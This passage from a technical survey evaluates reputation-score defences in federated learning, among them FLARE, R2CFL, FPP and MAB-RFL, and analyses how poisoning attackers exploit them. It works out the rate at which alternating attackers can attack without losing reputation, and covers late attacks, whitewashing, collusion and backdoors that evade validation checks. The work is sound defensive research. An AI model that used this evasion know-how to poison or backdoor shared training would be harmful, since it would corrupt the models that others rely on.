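| Anomaly | The update with those of the other clients in the round | 1 if the standardised distance d is at most 2.5, otherwise exp(−0.5(d − 2.5)) |
| Behaviour over time | How often the client takes part and how steady its response times are | 0.7 × participation rate + 0.3 / (1 + variance of response times) |

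The server combines the three measures using weights that it adjusts during training. It gives more weight to anomaly early on, when honest clients' updates vary a lot, and to consistency later.

Every client starts at 0.5, gains 0.05 after a good round and loses 0.15 after a suspicious one, so it takes three good rounds to make up for one bad one. The server compares the score with a threshold, Θ, which has a base value of 0.5:

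- A client at or above Θ is trusted and takes part fully.
- A client between Θ/2 and Θ is suspicious, and its update counts in proportion to its score.
- A client below Θ/2 is untrusted, and the server leaves its update out.

A new client starts with a reputation score of 0.5, which Younesi and colleagues describe as neutral. The base threshold is also 0.5, so at that setting a new client is trusted from the start.

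The threshold Θ rises as the model stabilizes and falls by half the share of clients that look suspicious. If 40% of a round's clients look suspicious, Θ drops from 0.5 to 0.3 and the cutoff for exclusion from 0.25 to 0.15. This is meant to avoid excluding too many honest clients, but it also makes the server more lenient when more clients are attacking.

A more basic problem with the consistency score is that it compares a client with its own history. It can detect an honest client that an attacker takes over halfway through training, but not a client that was malicious from the start. The fake clients in PoisonedFL push the model in the same direction every round. If each fake client's updates were otherwise identical from round to round, its consistency score would be a perfect 1. An honest client that trains on small random batches would score lower, because noise changes the direction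 of its update each round.

No part of this score's formula measures whether a client's updates harm the model's performance, although Younesi and colleagues say in discussing their results that the score tracks this.

The anomaly score is at least meant to measure the content of the update, but its formula must leave something out. In a model with 431,000 parameters, like the paper's MNIST model, an honest update that differs from the average by a typical amount in every parameter has a standardised distance of about 650. With a cut-off of 2.5, every client's anomaly score would be practically zero, so the paper's program presumably rescales the distance.

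In the published pseudocode, the server recalculates each selected client's reputation score from the three evidence scores before using it, which overwrites whatever the client gained or lost in the previous round. Taken literally, the pseudocode would let the slow gain and fast loss affect only clients that the server did not select.

Younesi and colleagues tested FLARE with 100 clients and repeated every test five times. The table shows the model's accuracy when 20% of the clients were malicious.

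| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 91.7% | 87.5% | 83.7% |
| Random noise | 90.6% | 88.6% | 86.3% |
| Inflated updates | 91.9% | 89.4% | 85.5% |
| Honest in 70% of rounds, malicious in 30% | 92.5% | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| Statistical Mimicry | 82.6% | 71.5% | 51.1% |
| A Little Is Enough | 86.3% | 29.3% | 22.6% |

FLARE defends well against the first four attacks but, except on MNIST, poorly against the last, A Little Is Enough. This would be expected of a score based on anomaly and consistency, because the attack keeps every parameter within the normal range and the attacker can push in the same direction every time.

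These accuracies are another reason to doubt the F1 scores that Younesi and colleagues report for FLARE. Under A Little Is Enough, the F1 scores equal the accuracies on all three datasets, and under Statistical Mimicry they are the same or nearly so. The F1 scores probably measure how well the model classified images rather than how many attackers FLARE found.

The tests give some idea of which parts of FLARE matter. Removing the intermediate class, so that clients were either included or excluded, lowered accuracy by 8.4 points on average. Removing the consistency score lowered it by 4.2 points, and removing the score for behaviour over time lowered it by 2.8. Accuracy also fell by 1.8 points when the researchers removed the privacy noise that clients add to their updates. This is odd because noise should make the server's job harder, so small differences in this comparison may not mean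 much.

FLARE's threat model allows malicious clients to collude but assumes that they "cannot forge identities". The reputation score depends heavily on that assumption. With the threshold at its base value, a client that starts with a score of 0.5 falls low enough to be excluded after two bad rounds. If it could register again under another name, it would be back at 0.5 and trusted.

### R2CFL: a score built on a filter

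R2CFL is a system for crowdsourced federated learning, in which strangers sign up for paid training tasks. Bouchiha and Blanc argue that earlier reputation systems measure something other than what the defence detects, so an attacker that gets past the defence can build a good reputation. They instead base the score directly on the defence's filtering decisions.

In each round, the server does the following:

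1. It applies nearest-neighbour mixing, but gives more weight to neighbours with good reputations.
2. It applies Multi-Krum to the results. With 20 workers, Multi-Krum keeps 13 and rejects seven.
3. It gives each worker a mark that combines the accept-or-reject decision with a softer measure of how far the worker's update lies from the others.
4. It updates the worker's score for the current task with a moving average, starting from 0.5.

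Reputation has no influence at the start and gains it gradually as a factor γ rises from 0. Each update's mixing weight blends an equal share with a share based on reputation, and γ is the proportion given to the reputation share. Suppose an average covers three updates whose senders have scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. With γ at 0, each update counts for a third. With γ at 0.5, the two trusted updates count for about 40% each and the distrusted one for 19%. A bad reputation therefore reduces an update's influence on its neighbours but doesn't remove it.

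The same factor also gives past rounds less weight in the score, because β is 0.95 × (1 − γ). Bouchiha and Blanc chose 0.95 to favour long-term consistency over short-term changes. But at the setting they recommend, γ reaches 0.5 by round 25, which lowers β to 0.475. The latest round then makes up more than half of the score and the last three almost 90%, so most of any advantage from a long record is gone.

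R2CFL keeps a second score for each worker that carries over from task to task. It drops faster after a poor result than it rises after a good one. For a worker with few completed tasks, the latest result almost replaces the old score, while an experienced worker's score changes more slowly.

Most of the tests had 20 workers, six of them malicious. The table shows the shares of malicious and honest workers that each defence rejected on GTSRB, a German traffic sign dataset, with IID data. Neurotoxin is a backdoor attack that avoids the model's most important parameters. The other attack, from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's 2021 work, is untargeted.

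| Defence | Neurotoxin: malicious | Neurotoxin: honest | Untargeted: malicious | Untargeted: honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 96.0% | 25.6% | 99.5% | 7.3% |
| FLAME | 98.4% | 38.2% | 99.5% | 16.4% |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing | 96.0% | 23.5% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| R2CFL | 96.0% | 22.9% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| AutoDFL | 18.3% | 30.8% | 85.2% | 6.4% |

R2CFL does well, but the same filter without reputation, called plain mixing here, performed similarly in nearly every test, including when Bouchiha and Blanc increased the number of workers. With 20 workers, R2CFL caught 96% of the malicious ones and plain mixing caught 97%. With 100, R2CFL caught 86% and plain mixing 85%. Bouchiha and Blanc say that the reputation mechanism follows the filter without improving or worsening it.

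Giving reputation more influence could hurt detection. In one test on traffic signs, the defense caught 97% of malicious workers when γ was set to rise to 0.5 and 92% when γ was set to rise to 1.

*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2025) gives each update a mark between 0 and 1 based on its distance from the geometric median. A client's score is a moving average of its marks, and its weight in each round is that score multiplied by the current mark. An update that looks bad enough gets no weight, however good the client's record.

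On records from a 5G network, the full system reached 98.66% accuracy, compared with 84.77% using only the current marks and 78.52% using only the scores. History clearly helped here, but Bulyan, which keeps no history, still reached 96.15% on the same data.

The attacks probably explain the difference. Sheikhi and colleagues used crude attacks, such as reversed and enlarged updates, against a simple model, and divided the training data uniformly among the clients. A client that attacks this obviously stands out repeatedly, so a few rounds of history are enough to identify it. In R2CFL's tests, the filter already caught nearly every attacker in a single round, so averaging its decisions helped little.

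### Simulated reputations

Bouchiha and Blanc also examined how well the scores separate honest workers from malicious ones. In R2CFL, honest workers ended with an average score of 0.82 and malicious ones with 0.10 on non-IID images of clothes, under A3FL, a backdoor attack that adapts its trigger to the model. They conclude that the scores accurately reflect the strength of the filter.

But Bouchiha and Blanc simulated these scores from the rejection rates they had measured, rather than recording them during the training runs. In every simulated round, all honest workers had the same probability of rejection, and all malicious workers had their own shared probability. The scores therefore reflect the filter's error rates.

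The simulation also spreads the filter's mistakes evenly across honest workers, but with real data they may fall mostly on a few. Suppose a filter rejects a quarter of 14 honest workers each round. It might reject each worker in one round out of four, and all of them would keep decent scores. With about the same error rate, it might instead reject the same three or four every round because their data is unusual, and their reputations would collapse. The small spread in the simulated scores therefore doesn't show that R2CFL is fair to workers with rare data.

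The gap between the two groups is also limited evidence of detection, because a gap of about 0.2 can appear without any detection. DeepSight, another defence in the comparison, rejected no workers, yet its simulated scores were 0.97 for honest workers and 0.76 for malicious ones. Its accept-or-reject decisions were the same for everyone, so they can't have produced this difference, which presumably came from the softer mark.

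### Scoring an update by what it does to the model

In AutoDFL, the last defence in R2CFL's comparison, the server tries out each update, measures how much it improves the model's accuracy and loss on validation data, and ranks the workers by the result. This measures an update's effect on the model more directly than checking whether the update looks unusual. In Bouchiha and Blanc's tests on images of clothes and CIFAR-10 images, AutoDFL caught more than 99% of the workers that tried to make the model worse at everything.

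AutoDFL failed against backdoors. When attackers used Neurotoxin on traffic-sign data, it caught only 18.3% of the malicious workers, while rejecting seven of the 20 workers at random would catch 35% on average. AutoDFL was also more likely to reject an honest worker than a malicious one, so the attackers' updates apparently scored better than average on the validation data. This is possible because the validation data contains no triggers, so an update that plants a backdoor can still improve the model on ordinary traffic signs.

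The results varied widely between tests. On CIFAR-10, AutoDFL caught 93% of the Neurotoxin workers with IID data but 54% with non-IID data. Another team measured these rates in a comparison meant to show the strengths of R2CFL. In the simulated scores, AutoDFL's malicious workers ended no higher than 0.42, although the accompanying text gives values up to 0.85.

Testing every update is also slow. AutoDFL took 17.5 seconds to combine one round's updates from 20 workers and 97 seconds for 200, while R2CFL took 0.3 and 2.3 seconds.

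Open projects to train language models have used the same kind of evidence. They let anyone with suitable hardware contribute, without vetting. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that scored the contributors to a model with 1.2 billion parameters and paid them in cryptocurrency tokens.

Gauntlet starts with quick checks that a contributor is online, reliable and working from the current version of the model. It then measures the model's loss before and after applying the contributor's update. It feeds the results into OpenSkill, a rating method like those used to rank players in online games. A contributor's rating therefore depends on how its updates have compared with other contributors' over time, not on a fixed standard. Gauntlet also checks for contributors who copy someone else's work.

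Paying contributors for lowering the loss gives them a reason to do useful training, which a score based on resemblance doesn't. It is much less clear that these payments would protect the model from a patient attacker. AutoDFL's failure suggests that an update could earn a good rating by lowering the loss on ordinary text, even if it also teaches the model a hidden behaviour.

### Scoring when nobody can be blamed

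All of these systems examine each client's update separately. If secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, the server can detect that a round went badly but not which clients were responsible. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2024) instead lowers the score of every client that took part in a bad round.

The FPP system gives every client a starting score of 1. At the beginning of each round, the server picks a group of clients at random, favoring those with higher scores. These clients test the current model on their own data and report the loss. If the average loss is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server goes back to the approved model and multiplies the score of every client that trained in the previous round by 0.85. If the loss is acceptable, the server instead multiplies those scores by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1.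 The clients that reported the highest losses then do the next round of training, since the model has the most to learn from their data.

An honest client's score drops to 0.85 when it trains alongside an attacker and returns to 1 after its next good round. The score of an attacker that ruins every round it joins never recovers, and falls to about 0.05 after 18 rounds.

The tests had 12 clients, one of them malicious. The attacker ended with a score of around 0.05 and the honest clients with at least 0.85. The server chose nine clients to test the model and six of those to train it. The attacker's chance of being among the nine fell from 75% at the start to about 7% with a score of 0.05.

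The model reached about 80% accuracy, nearly the same as without an attack, whether the attacker sent random noise or reversed its gradient. The trimmed mean did equally well in both cases, but it requires access to the individual updates. Plain averaging failed completely.

FPP should also cope with somewhat more attackers than that. If a fifth of the clients are malicious and the server picks six at random, about two-thirds of the rounds an honest client joins will include an attacker, and at first its score will tend to fall. But the attackers' scores fall faster, because they fall in every round the attackers join, and the server gradually picks fewer of them. It is hard to say how much training time would be lost in the meantime, because Assumpcao and Villas didn't test more than one attacker.

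A bigger limitation is that the server relies on loss figures that the clients report, which a malicious client can falsify. The threshold is also generous. An attack that raises the loss by 20% still counts as a success, and everybody who took part in it is rewarded. A backdoor might not raise the loss at all. Assumpcao and Villas leave backdoors to future work, but a score that changes only when the whole model gets visibly worse seems unlikely to catch one.

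## How attackers earn and misuse a good reputation

An attacker who knows the server keeps reputation scores can behave well to raise their score, then attack when the damage is worth the penalty. The table lists five ways to do this and the assumption each one breaks.

| Strategy | Assumption it breaks | Possible reply | Cost to honest clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating honest and malicious rounds | A client behaves much the same way in every round | Slower gains and larger penalties | False alarms ruin the scores of clients with unusual data |
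| Building trust before one late attack | A good record predicts good behaviour | Decay of old evidence; limits on influence | Reliable clients gain less influence |
| Replacing a bad identity with a new one | A record stays with whoever earned it | Probation, fees or deposits | Newcomers have to wait or pay |
| Colluding to shift the consensus | The clients that define normal behaviour are mostly honest | Penalties for updates that are too alike | Clients with similar data look like colluders |
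| Taking over a trusted client | The same person controls the client throughout | Checks for sudden changes | Clients whose data has really changed look suspicious |

### Alternating honest and malicious rounds

Suppose a server adds 0.02 to a client's score whenever it accepts the client's update and subtracts 0.10 whenever it flags one. An attacker sends malicious updates in a share a of its rounds, and the server flags each of them with probability q. If the server never flags an honest update, the attacker's score changes by this much in an average round:

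$$0.02\,(1 - aq) - 0.10\,aq = 0.02 - 0.12\,aq$$

The attacker's reputation score holds steady when a = 1/(6q), where a is the share of rounds in which it attacks and q is the share of attacks the server catches. If the server catches every attack, the attacker needs five honest rounds to make up for each malicious one, so it can attack in one round out of six. If the server catches half the attacks, the attacker can attack in one round out of three. If the server catches one in six or fewer, the attacker can attack in every round.

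| Chance that the server flags an attack | Share of rounds the attacker can attack | Share of rounds with an unflagged attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | 0% |
| 75% | 22% | 6% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 25% | 67% | 50% |
| 16.7% | 100% | 83% |

The last column matters if the server leaves flagged updates out of the model, because an attacker whose every attack is flagged would keep its score but do no damage. The score therefore adds the least protection where the filter is weakest.

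The calculation ignores any upper or lower limit on the score. It also assumes that the server is equally likely to flag every attack and that the attacker roughly knows that probability. The results are averages, and actual scores vary by chance. If the server catches half the attacks and the attacker attacks in every third round, its score will typically drift up or down by about 0.35 over 100 rounds, so a careful attacker would attack a little less often.

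The same limit applies to honest clients, whose scores fall if the server wrongly flags them in more than one round out of six. In general, if the server adds g after a good round and subtracts l after a bad one, a client's score falls once the share of rounds in which it is flagged exceeds g / (g + l). Halving the gain to 0.01 lowers this limit to one round out of 11, both for attacks by a client that is always caught and for false alarms against an honest one. Under backdoor attacks, the defences in Bouchiha and Blanc's tests that caught any attackers wrongly rejected 22% to 47% of honest clients. An honest client wrongly flagged in 25% of rounds would lose half a point in 50 rounds under the example rule.

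Some published rules are more lenient than the example. FLARE adds 0.05 to a client's score for a good round and subtracts 0.15 for a bad one, so an attacker can misbehave in up to one round in four without its score falling over time. Younesi and colleagues tested an alternating attacker only slightly above that limit, at 30%. FPP multiplies the score by 0.85 after a bad round and by 1.2 after a good one. An attacker could therefore misbehave in every second round it joined and keep its score between 0.85 and 1, the range in which honest clients' scores ended.

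### Learning when to attack

An attacker could do better than alternate on a fixed schedule by waiting for moments when an attack would do the most damage or hurt its reputation least. In *Learning to evade*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of when to attack as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of making a series of decisions with incomplete information. The attacker can't see its own reputation score, so it has to estimate the score from clues, which might include how often the server selects its clients, and then decide whether to attack or behave honestly.

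The attacker makes these decisions with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The method generally simulates many possible futures for each available move and picks the move with the best average result. The attacker uses it to balance long-term damage against the risk of detection.

With 20% of clients malicious, the attack cut accuracy on MNIST to 26.64%, compared with 92.71% under a static attack and 89.82% under another adaptive attack. These figures come from the abstract, which doesn't describe the malicious updates, how much clients' data differed or how the two weaker attacks worked. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gap in accuracy came from better timing.

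The defence in that test was MAB-RFL, from *Shielding Federated Learning* by Wan, Hu and colleagues (2022). They argue that a server should stop selecting clients it has caught. In a small example with 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, a server that picked ten at random and discarded the malicious updates ended with accuracy about 5% lower than one that picked ten honest clients.

MAB-RFL treats clients like slot machines with unknown payouts. For each client, the server counts how many updates it has judged benign (B) and malicious (M), starting both counts at 1. Each round, it draws the client's chance of selection from a Beta distribution with mean B / (B + M). A new client's chance is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so the server still tries clients it knows little about.

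The server never discards old verdicts, which helps an attacker with a long honest record. After 100 benign verdicts, a client's average chance of selection is 99%, and 20 malicious verdicts reduce it only to 83%. A new client that received 20 malicious verdicts straight away would have a chance of about 5%. Liu and colleagues' result may therefore apply more to scores without decay than to reputation systems in general. The server also drops any update that it flags, so good timing alone can't damage the model, and some of the attacker's malicious updates must have got past the filter.

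Decay would limit the value of a long record. If the server multiplied both counts by 0.95 before adding each new verdict, even a perfect record would count for only about 20 verdicts, and 14 malicious ones would bring the client's chance below 50%. But malicious verdicts would lose weight just as quickly, so an attacker could wait until they counted for little.

*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) models each client's trustworthiness as something the server can't observe directly and has to estimate over many rounds.

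*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* instead makes the server depend as little as possible on the past. In each round, the server draws a number J, which is 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and so on. Clients compute gradients on batches of 1, 2^(J−1) and 2^J examples. The server combines each set with a robust rule to get g⁰, g^(J−1) and g^J, and usually updates the model with

$$g = g^0 + 2^J\,(g^J - g^{J-1})$$

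Each J comes up with probability 1/2^J, which cancels the factor 2^J. On average, the corrections therefore add up to the difference between the smallest batch and the largest, and the result is as accurate as if every client had used a very large batch. This leaves attackers little noise to hide in. The average number of gradients per round grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T.

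The method trains almost as fast as it would against a fixed set of attackers if clients change behaviour in no more than about √T of the T training rounds. Ignoring constants, that is 100 rounds out of 10,000. A single attacker who attacks in one round out of six changes behaviour in about 3,300 rounds, far more than the guarantee covers. The proof also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution.

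### Building trust for a late attack

An attacker may need only one successful attack. Sheikhi and colleagues warn that a client could behave well to gain trust and attack later. If it waits until training is nearly over, it no longer needs its reputation, so a lower score doesn't deter it. Under the example rule, a client with a score of 1 could send five flagged updates before its score fell below 0.5. If the server only gives less weight to updates from low-scoring clients, all five would still affect the model.

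The attacker may not have to do useful work to earn its reputation. *ACE* (2024) studies malicious clients that craft their updates to maximise the total contribution score the server gives them. A client with little or no good data might build a good reputation this way.

A server can protect itself by checking every update, whatever the sender's reputation. Bouchiha and Blanc's system requires every update to pass Multi-Krum. When they delayed a backdoor attack until round 30 or round 60, the system still caught at least 98% of malicious workers and kept the backdoor's success rate below 10%.

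The share of honest workers rejected rose from 0% to 13% when the attack started at round 60, and from 7% to 26% under plain Multi-Krum. Bouchiha and Blanc suggest that late attackers have had more time to blend in. But Multi-Krum rejects seven of the 20 workers in every round, so when nobody is attacking, all seven are honest. This simpler explanation fits the Multi-Krum figures almost exactly.

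Another reply is to limit the total damage a client can do. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe such a rule, the Influence Limiter, which they introduced in 2007 for websites that recommend films or books. People sometimes create fake accounts on these sites to promote a product. The system measures how much each person's ratings have improved or worsened its predictions so far, and uses the total to limit the harm that the next rating can do:

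$$\text{maximum harm}_i = \frac{c}{n} + \text{improvement so far}_i - \text{harm so far}_i$$

Here n is the number of fake accounts the system is designed to withstand, and c is the total damage it will tolerate. With n = 100 and c = 1, a new account can do 0.01 units of harm. An account that has improved predictions by 0.30 can later do 0.31 units of harm, but its net damage is still 0.01. A hundred fake accounts can do at most one unit of net damage between them, regardless of when they attack or how many honest users there are.

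The limits also make the system ignore useful ratings from honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest person grows at most with the logarithm of n/c. With c = 1, preparing for 10,000 fakes instead of 100 doubles this maximum loss. They also proved that any system with the same protection must lose about as much in the worst case. A system protected against unlimited fakes, they showed, would have to ignore everyone.

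A federated learning server could use the same rule if it could measure how much each update helped or harmed the model. The server would need suitable validation data, and it would probably still miss backdoors, as AutoDFL did. Resnick and Sami's guarantee covers only immediate damage, so it wouldn't cover an update that does little harm itself but makes later ones more harmful.

### Starting again under a new name

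An attacker with a ruined reputation can register again under a new identity, which is called whitewashing. This helps the attacker whenever the new identity has a better score than the old one. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), every client starts with the maximum score of 1.0. Attackers who began reversing their gradients in round 10 fell below 0.3 by round 30, while honest clients stayed above 0.85. A new account could therefore outrank an honest client with a long record.

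Some attackers in that test regained part of their reputation around rounds 40 to 50 by sending honest updates. The reputation score is a moving average that gives the previous score a weight of 0.9, which slows such recoveries. A client with perfect marks would need about 15 rounds to climb from 0.3 to 0.85, but it would return to 1.0 immediately if it registered again.

Other defences that track clients over time have the same weakness, as *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) points out. Krum and the median avoid it because they only require a limit on the number of malicious clients in each round.

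*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models what happens when anyone can change names for free. Players meet at random and choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point, and if neither does, both get 0. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 point and the other gains 2. Everyone can see the history of every name, but nobody can tell a genuine newcomer from an old player with a new name.

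When names are permanent, players can sustain almost complete cooperation by punishing anyone who cheats, but a cheat who can freely change names can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players can prevent this by making newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes exploit them in return. A cheat then loses more by starting again than they gain by cheating.

Dues also penalize honest newcomers. If a tenth of the players leave and are replaced in each period, the average player loses about 0.53 points over a ten-period lifetime. Friedman and Resnick considered a gentler convention that punishes newcomers only if someone cheated in the previous period, but in a large group someone makes a mistake in almost every period, so newcomers would nearly always be punished. They proved that no stable arrangement can do significantly better than dues in a large group where players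 occasionally make mistakes.

A federated learning server can put newcomers on probation. Suppose a new client starts with a score of 0.2, and the server uses its updates only once the score reaches 0.5. Under the example rule, this takes 15 accepted updates if there are no false alarms. An honest client that the server wrongly flags 5% of the time needs about 21 rounds on average, and one flagged 10% of the time needs about 38. If the server selects a tenth of the clients in each round, these waits become about 210 and 380 training rounds. The clients with the most unusual data wait longest, and the model learns nothing from them in the meantime.

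*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) argues that making participants start with a low reputation and build it slowly discourages whitewashing and Sybil attacks. In its simulation of 500 rounds, a participant that turned good reached the average reputation of good participants only around round 360. But an attacker can build reputations for many fake identities at the same time, which takes little longer than building one and provides replacements whenever an identity is caught.

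An entry fee avoids this problem because it is charged separately for each identity. But Friedman and Resnick point out that people value money differently. A fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may also keep out honest players who are poor. This seems especially likely in federated learning, where a phone owner gains only a slightly better keyboard, while a company might gain a lot by sabotaging a competitor's model.

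A deposit that the server returns to well-behaved clients is fairer in principle. Friedman and Resnick note that somebody has to decide who forfeits it, and a federated server could do that. But if the server wrongly flags 5% of honest updates, an honest client has a 40% chance of being flagged at least once in ten rounds, so a single flag shouldn't be enough to lose the deposit.

Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person one permanent pseudonym per community. An intermediary checks who the person is and signs a certificate for the pseudonym. A blind signature lets it do this without seeing the pseudonym, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The community can then trust newcomers immediately, but only if the intermediary can reliably tell one person from another.

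### Making bad updates look like the consensus

When a reputation score rewards agreement with the group, attackers who carry enough weight in the group can turn the score against honest clients. Suppose six honest clients send an update of 1 and four attackers send −1. If every client counts equally, the average is 0.2, so the honest clients match its sign and gain reputation. But if the server weights updates by reputation, and the attackers have built scores of 0.9 while the honest clients have scores of 0.5, the weighted sum is 3.0 − 3.6 = −0.6. Now the attackers match the sign, so their scores rise and the honest clients' scores fall, which gives the attackers more influence in the next round.

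A server can avoid this feedback by comparing clients with an unweighted average or median, though this still fails if attackers outnumber honest clients. Attackers can also exploit peer grading. Sheikhi and colleagues note that colluding clients can give one another good marks.

To counter collusion, MAB-RFL links any two clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction and rejects the largest linked group. Wan and colleagues found that honest updates point in less similar directions as training progresses, even with IID data, so the server gradually lowers the similarity required to link clients. Like FoolsGold, this test could penalise honest clients with nearly identical data and miss colluders who add noise to their updates.

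### Taking over a trusted client

An attacker who breaks into an established client gets its reputation without earning it. Buying an account may be easier. Friedman and Resnick mention earlier economic models in which players sell their names when they leave.

Compromising a few real clients can also make fake ones more effective. *Fake or Compromised?* reports tests on FEMNIST with 3,400 initial clients. In these tests, 378 fakes lowered accuracy by 4.9 points at an estimated cost of $378, while 11 compromised clients and 366 fakes lowered it by 8.1 points for $1,100. The compromised clients presumably helped because they had real data. In a system with reputation scores, they would also have brought good records.

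The server can compare a client's new updates with its old ones and return the client to probation after a sudden change. But an honest hospital's updates may also change suddenly when it buys a new scanner, and an attacker can avoid a sudden change by slowly increasing the malicious part of its updates. Capping every client's weight limits the damage even if the server doesn't detect the takeover, but it also reduces the influence of honest clients with a lot of useful data.

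### A claim to withstand 60% strategic clients

Cai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework for Strategic Behaviors in Federated Learning*, report that their system, FedRep, works well even when 60% of clients behave strategically. This would be remarkable if the clients were attackers, but Cai and colleagues explicitly exclude clients that send random noise or mislabel their data. The strategic clients in their tests mostly save effort:

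- Lazy clients perform only 20% of the training steps.
- Intermittent clients skip half of the rounds.
- "Cold-start" deceivers train honestly for the first 60 of 200 rounds and then become lazy.
- Colluders coordinate lazy updates in groups of three to five.

A lazy client's update still tends to point in a useful direction. With 40% strategic clients, even plain averaging reached 68.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.1% for FedRep. Cai and colleagues report the same 77.1% for FedRep with 60% strategic clients, so either the additional strategic clients made no difference or one of the figures is wrong.

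FedRep scores each client with a moving average of three measures: how closely its update agrees with the sum of all updates in the round, how often it takes part, and how steady the length of its updates is. Like Xu and Lyu's score, the agreement measure would probably reward attackers who formed a majority.

The theoretical argument for robustness doesn't rule this out. Cai and colleagues show that strategic clients have less influence when they score lower than honest clients, but this assumes that the server can already tell them apart. In their tests, honest clients scored above 0.85 and lazy ones below 0.3. At those two values, and with equal amounts of data, strategic clients making up 60% of the group would still control about 35% of the average. If they kept scoring as high as honest clients, they would control 60%.

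The published formula also doesn't fit the reported scores. Agreement counts for 50% of the score and participation for 30%, and the steadiness term is never positive. The server picks a tenth of the clients in each round, so even a client that is always available takes part in only about 10% of rounds. Its average score could be at most 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.53, yet honest clients scored above 0.85. The program presumably measures participation differently.

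Cai and colleagues also prove that clients do best by working honestly if the rewards are large enough compared with the effort saved by cheating. Such rewards may persuade a lazy client to work, but they may not deter a saboteur who values damage more than payment.

One paper acknowledges that a client could behave honestly for long periods and attack only occasionally, which it calls "reputation masking". It proposes having a person inspect any client whose score drops suddenly after a long stable period, but an attacker who stays within the break-even limit might never cause such a drop. The paper also reports that clustering found 85% of colluding groups, with fewer than 5% false positives, but those groups were coordinating lazy updates.

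FedRep also helps honest newcomers by basing their initial reputation on their first five rounds. They caught up with established clients after 20 rounds, compared with more than 40 when everyone started with the same fixed score. When a fifth of the clients were new in round 100, accuracy fell by 3.5% instead of 9.7%. An attacker with a new identity could get the same head start by behaving well for only five rounds.

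## Checking who a participant is and what it computed

Because an attacker can earn a good reputation score or replace a bad one, the server may want stronger evidence. There are six things it might try to establish about a client:

1. The identity is unique, so nobody is running several clients.
2. The device is genuine, and not a simulated phone on a rented computer.
3. The program is the one the server distributed.
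4. The update is within set bounds, such as a maximum length.
5. The client executed the training correctly, so its update follows from its data.
6. The data is truthful.

The first five can be true while the last is false. Suppose somebody enrols one phone under their own name, leaves its software unmodified, and fills it with photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks. The identity is unique, the phone and program are genuine, and the update has an ordinary length and is correctly computed. The update still teaches the model the backdoor that Wang and colleagues planted.

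### Certificates and deposits

A certificate links a client to an identity that an authority has checked. The client generates a public key and a secret key. The authority checks who the client is, then signs a statement that the public key belongs to the client. When the client connects, the server sends a random number and the client signs it with the secret key. An attacker can't reuse a recorded answer, because the number is different each time.

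A stolen key works until the authority cancels the certificate. If the key is stored in a security chip that never releases it, a thief can't extract it, but malware on the device can still use the chip to sign.

How well certificates limit fake identities depends on what the authority certifies. Twenty hospitals can look each other up in an official register. If the authority certifies devices, an attacker can have one identity per device. Certifying email addresses hardly limits the attacker. Stricter checks exclude people without the right documents, and probably many who don't want to give their name to a keyboard app.

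*End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (Lee, Heiss and colleagues, 2024) reduces the loss of privacy by letting a device prove at registration that it has a valid certificate without disclosing the certificate. A system like this also has to detect when the same certificate is used to register twice. It can do this with a code that is always the same for a given certificate but doesn't reveal which certificate it is.

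Where there is no authority, the server can require a deposit. Bouchiha and Blanc's crowdsourcing system can require collateral from workers before they join a task. The attacker loses a deposit only if the server catches the fake. Suppose the deposit is 50 dollars and the server catches one fake in 50. A thousand fakes then tie up 50,000 dollars but lose only 1,000 on average. Deposits are therefore weakest against the attacks that are hardest to detect. They also exclude people who can't afford them, and an attacker who takes over somebody else's account risks only the owner's deposit.

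### Attestation and trusted hardware

Google wanted phones to take part anonymously, so its server couldn't ask for a certificate with a user's name on it. Instead, it used Android's remote attestation to check that the device and the app were genuine (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019, *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*). In a typical design, the manufacturer puts a signing key in the phone's secure hardware. The server sends a random number, and the hardware signs a statement containing that number, the state of the operating system at startup, and the identity of the app that made the request.

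This should block the free phone simulators that Cao and Gong describe as a source of fake clients. A simulator has no such key, so the attacker needs a real phone for each fake client. Bonawitz and colleagues claim only some protection against poisoning by compromised devices, and they do not address "content farms", where people use real, unmodified phones to steer the model.

The statement may also be out of date, because if malware takes over the phone after it has started, the hardware can still truthfully report that it started correctly. An attacker who extracts the signing key can make any number of computers pass as that phone. The server can block the key once it detects the theft, but some manufacturers give a whole batch of phones the same key so that it doesn't identify the owner, and blocking it excludes every honest owner in the batch. Attestation also excludes phones that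 are too old to support it, and often those whose owners have installed a different operating system, even a more secure one.

Trusted execution environments can extend the check from the device to the training itself. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program in its sealed area and signs it together with the program's output. The server compares the fingerprint with that of the approved training program. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) links these signed records across the training and aggregation tasks, so that a verifier can trace how the final model was produced.

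As long as the hardware is secure, a client can send only updates that the approved program produced, but it can still give the program false data. An attacker who extracts the processor's key can sign any update as if the approved program had computed it. Clients without suitable processors can't take part. George, Mishra and Abidin (2026) also point out in *PoCoFL* that relying on evidence from the processor ties the system to one kind of hardware.

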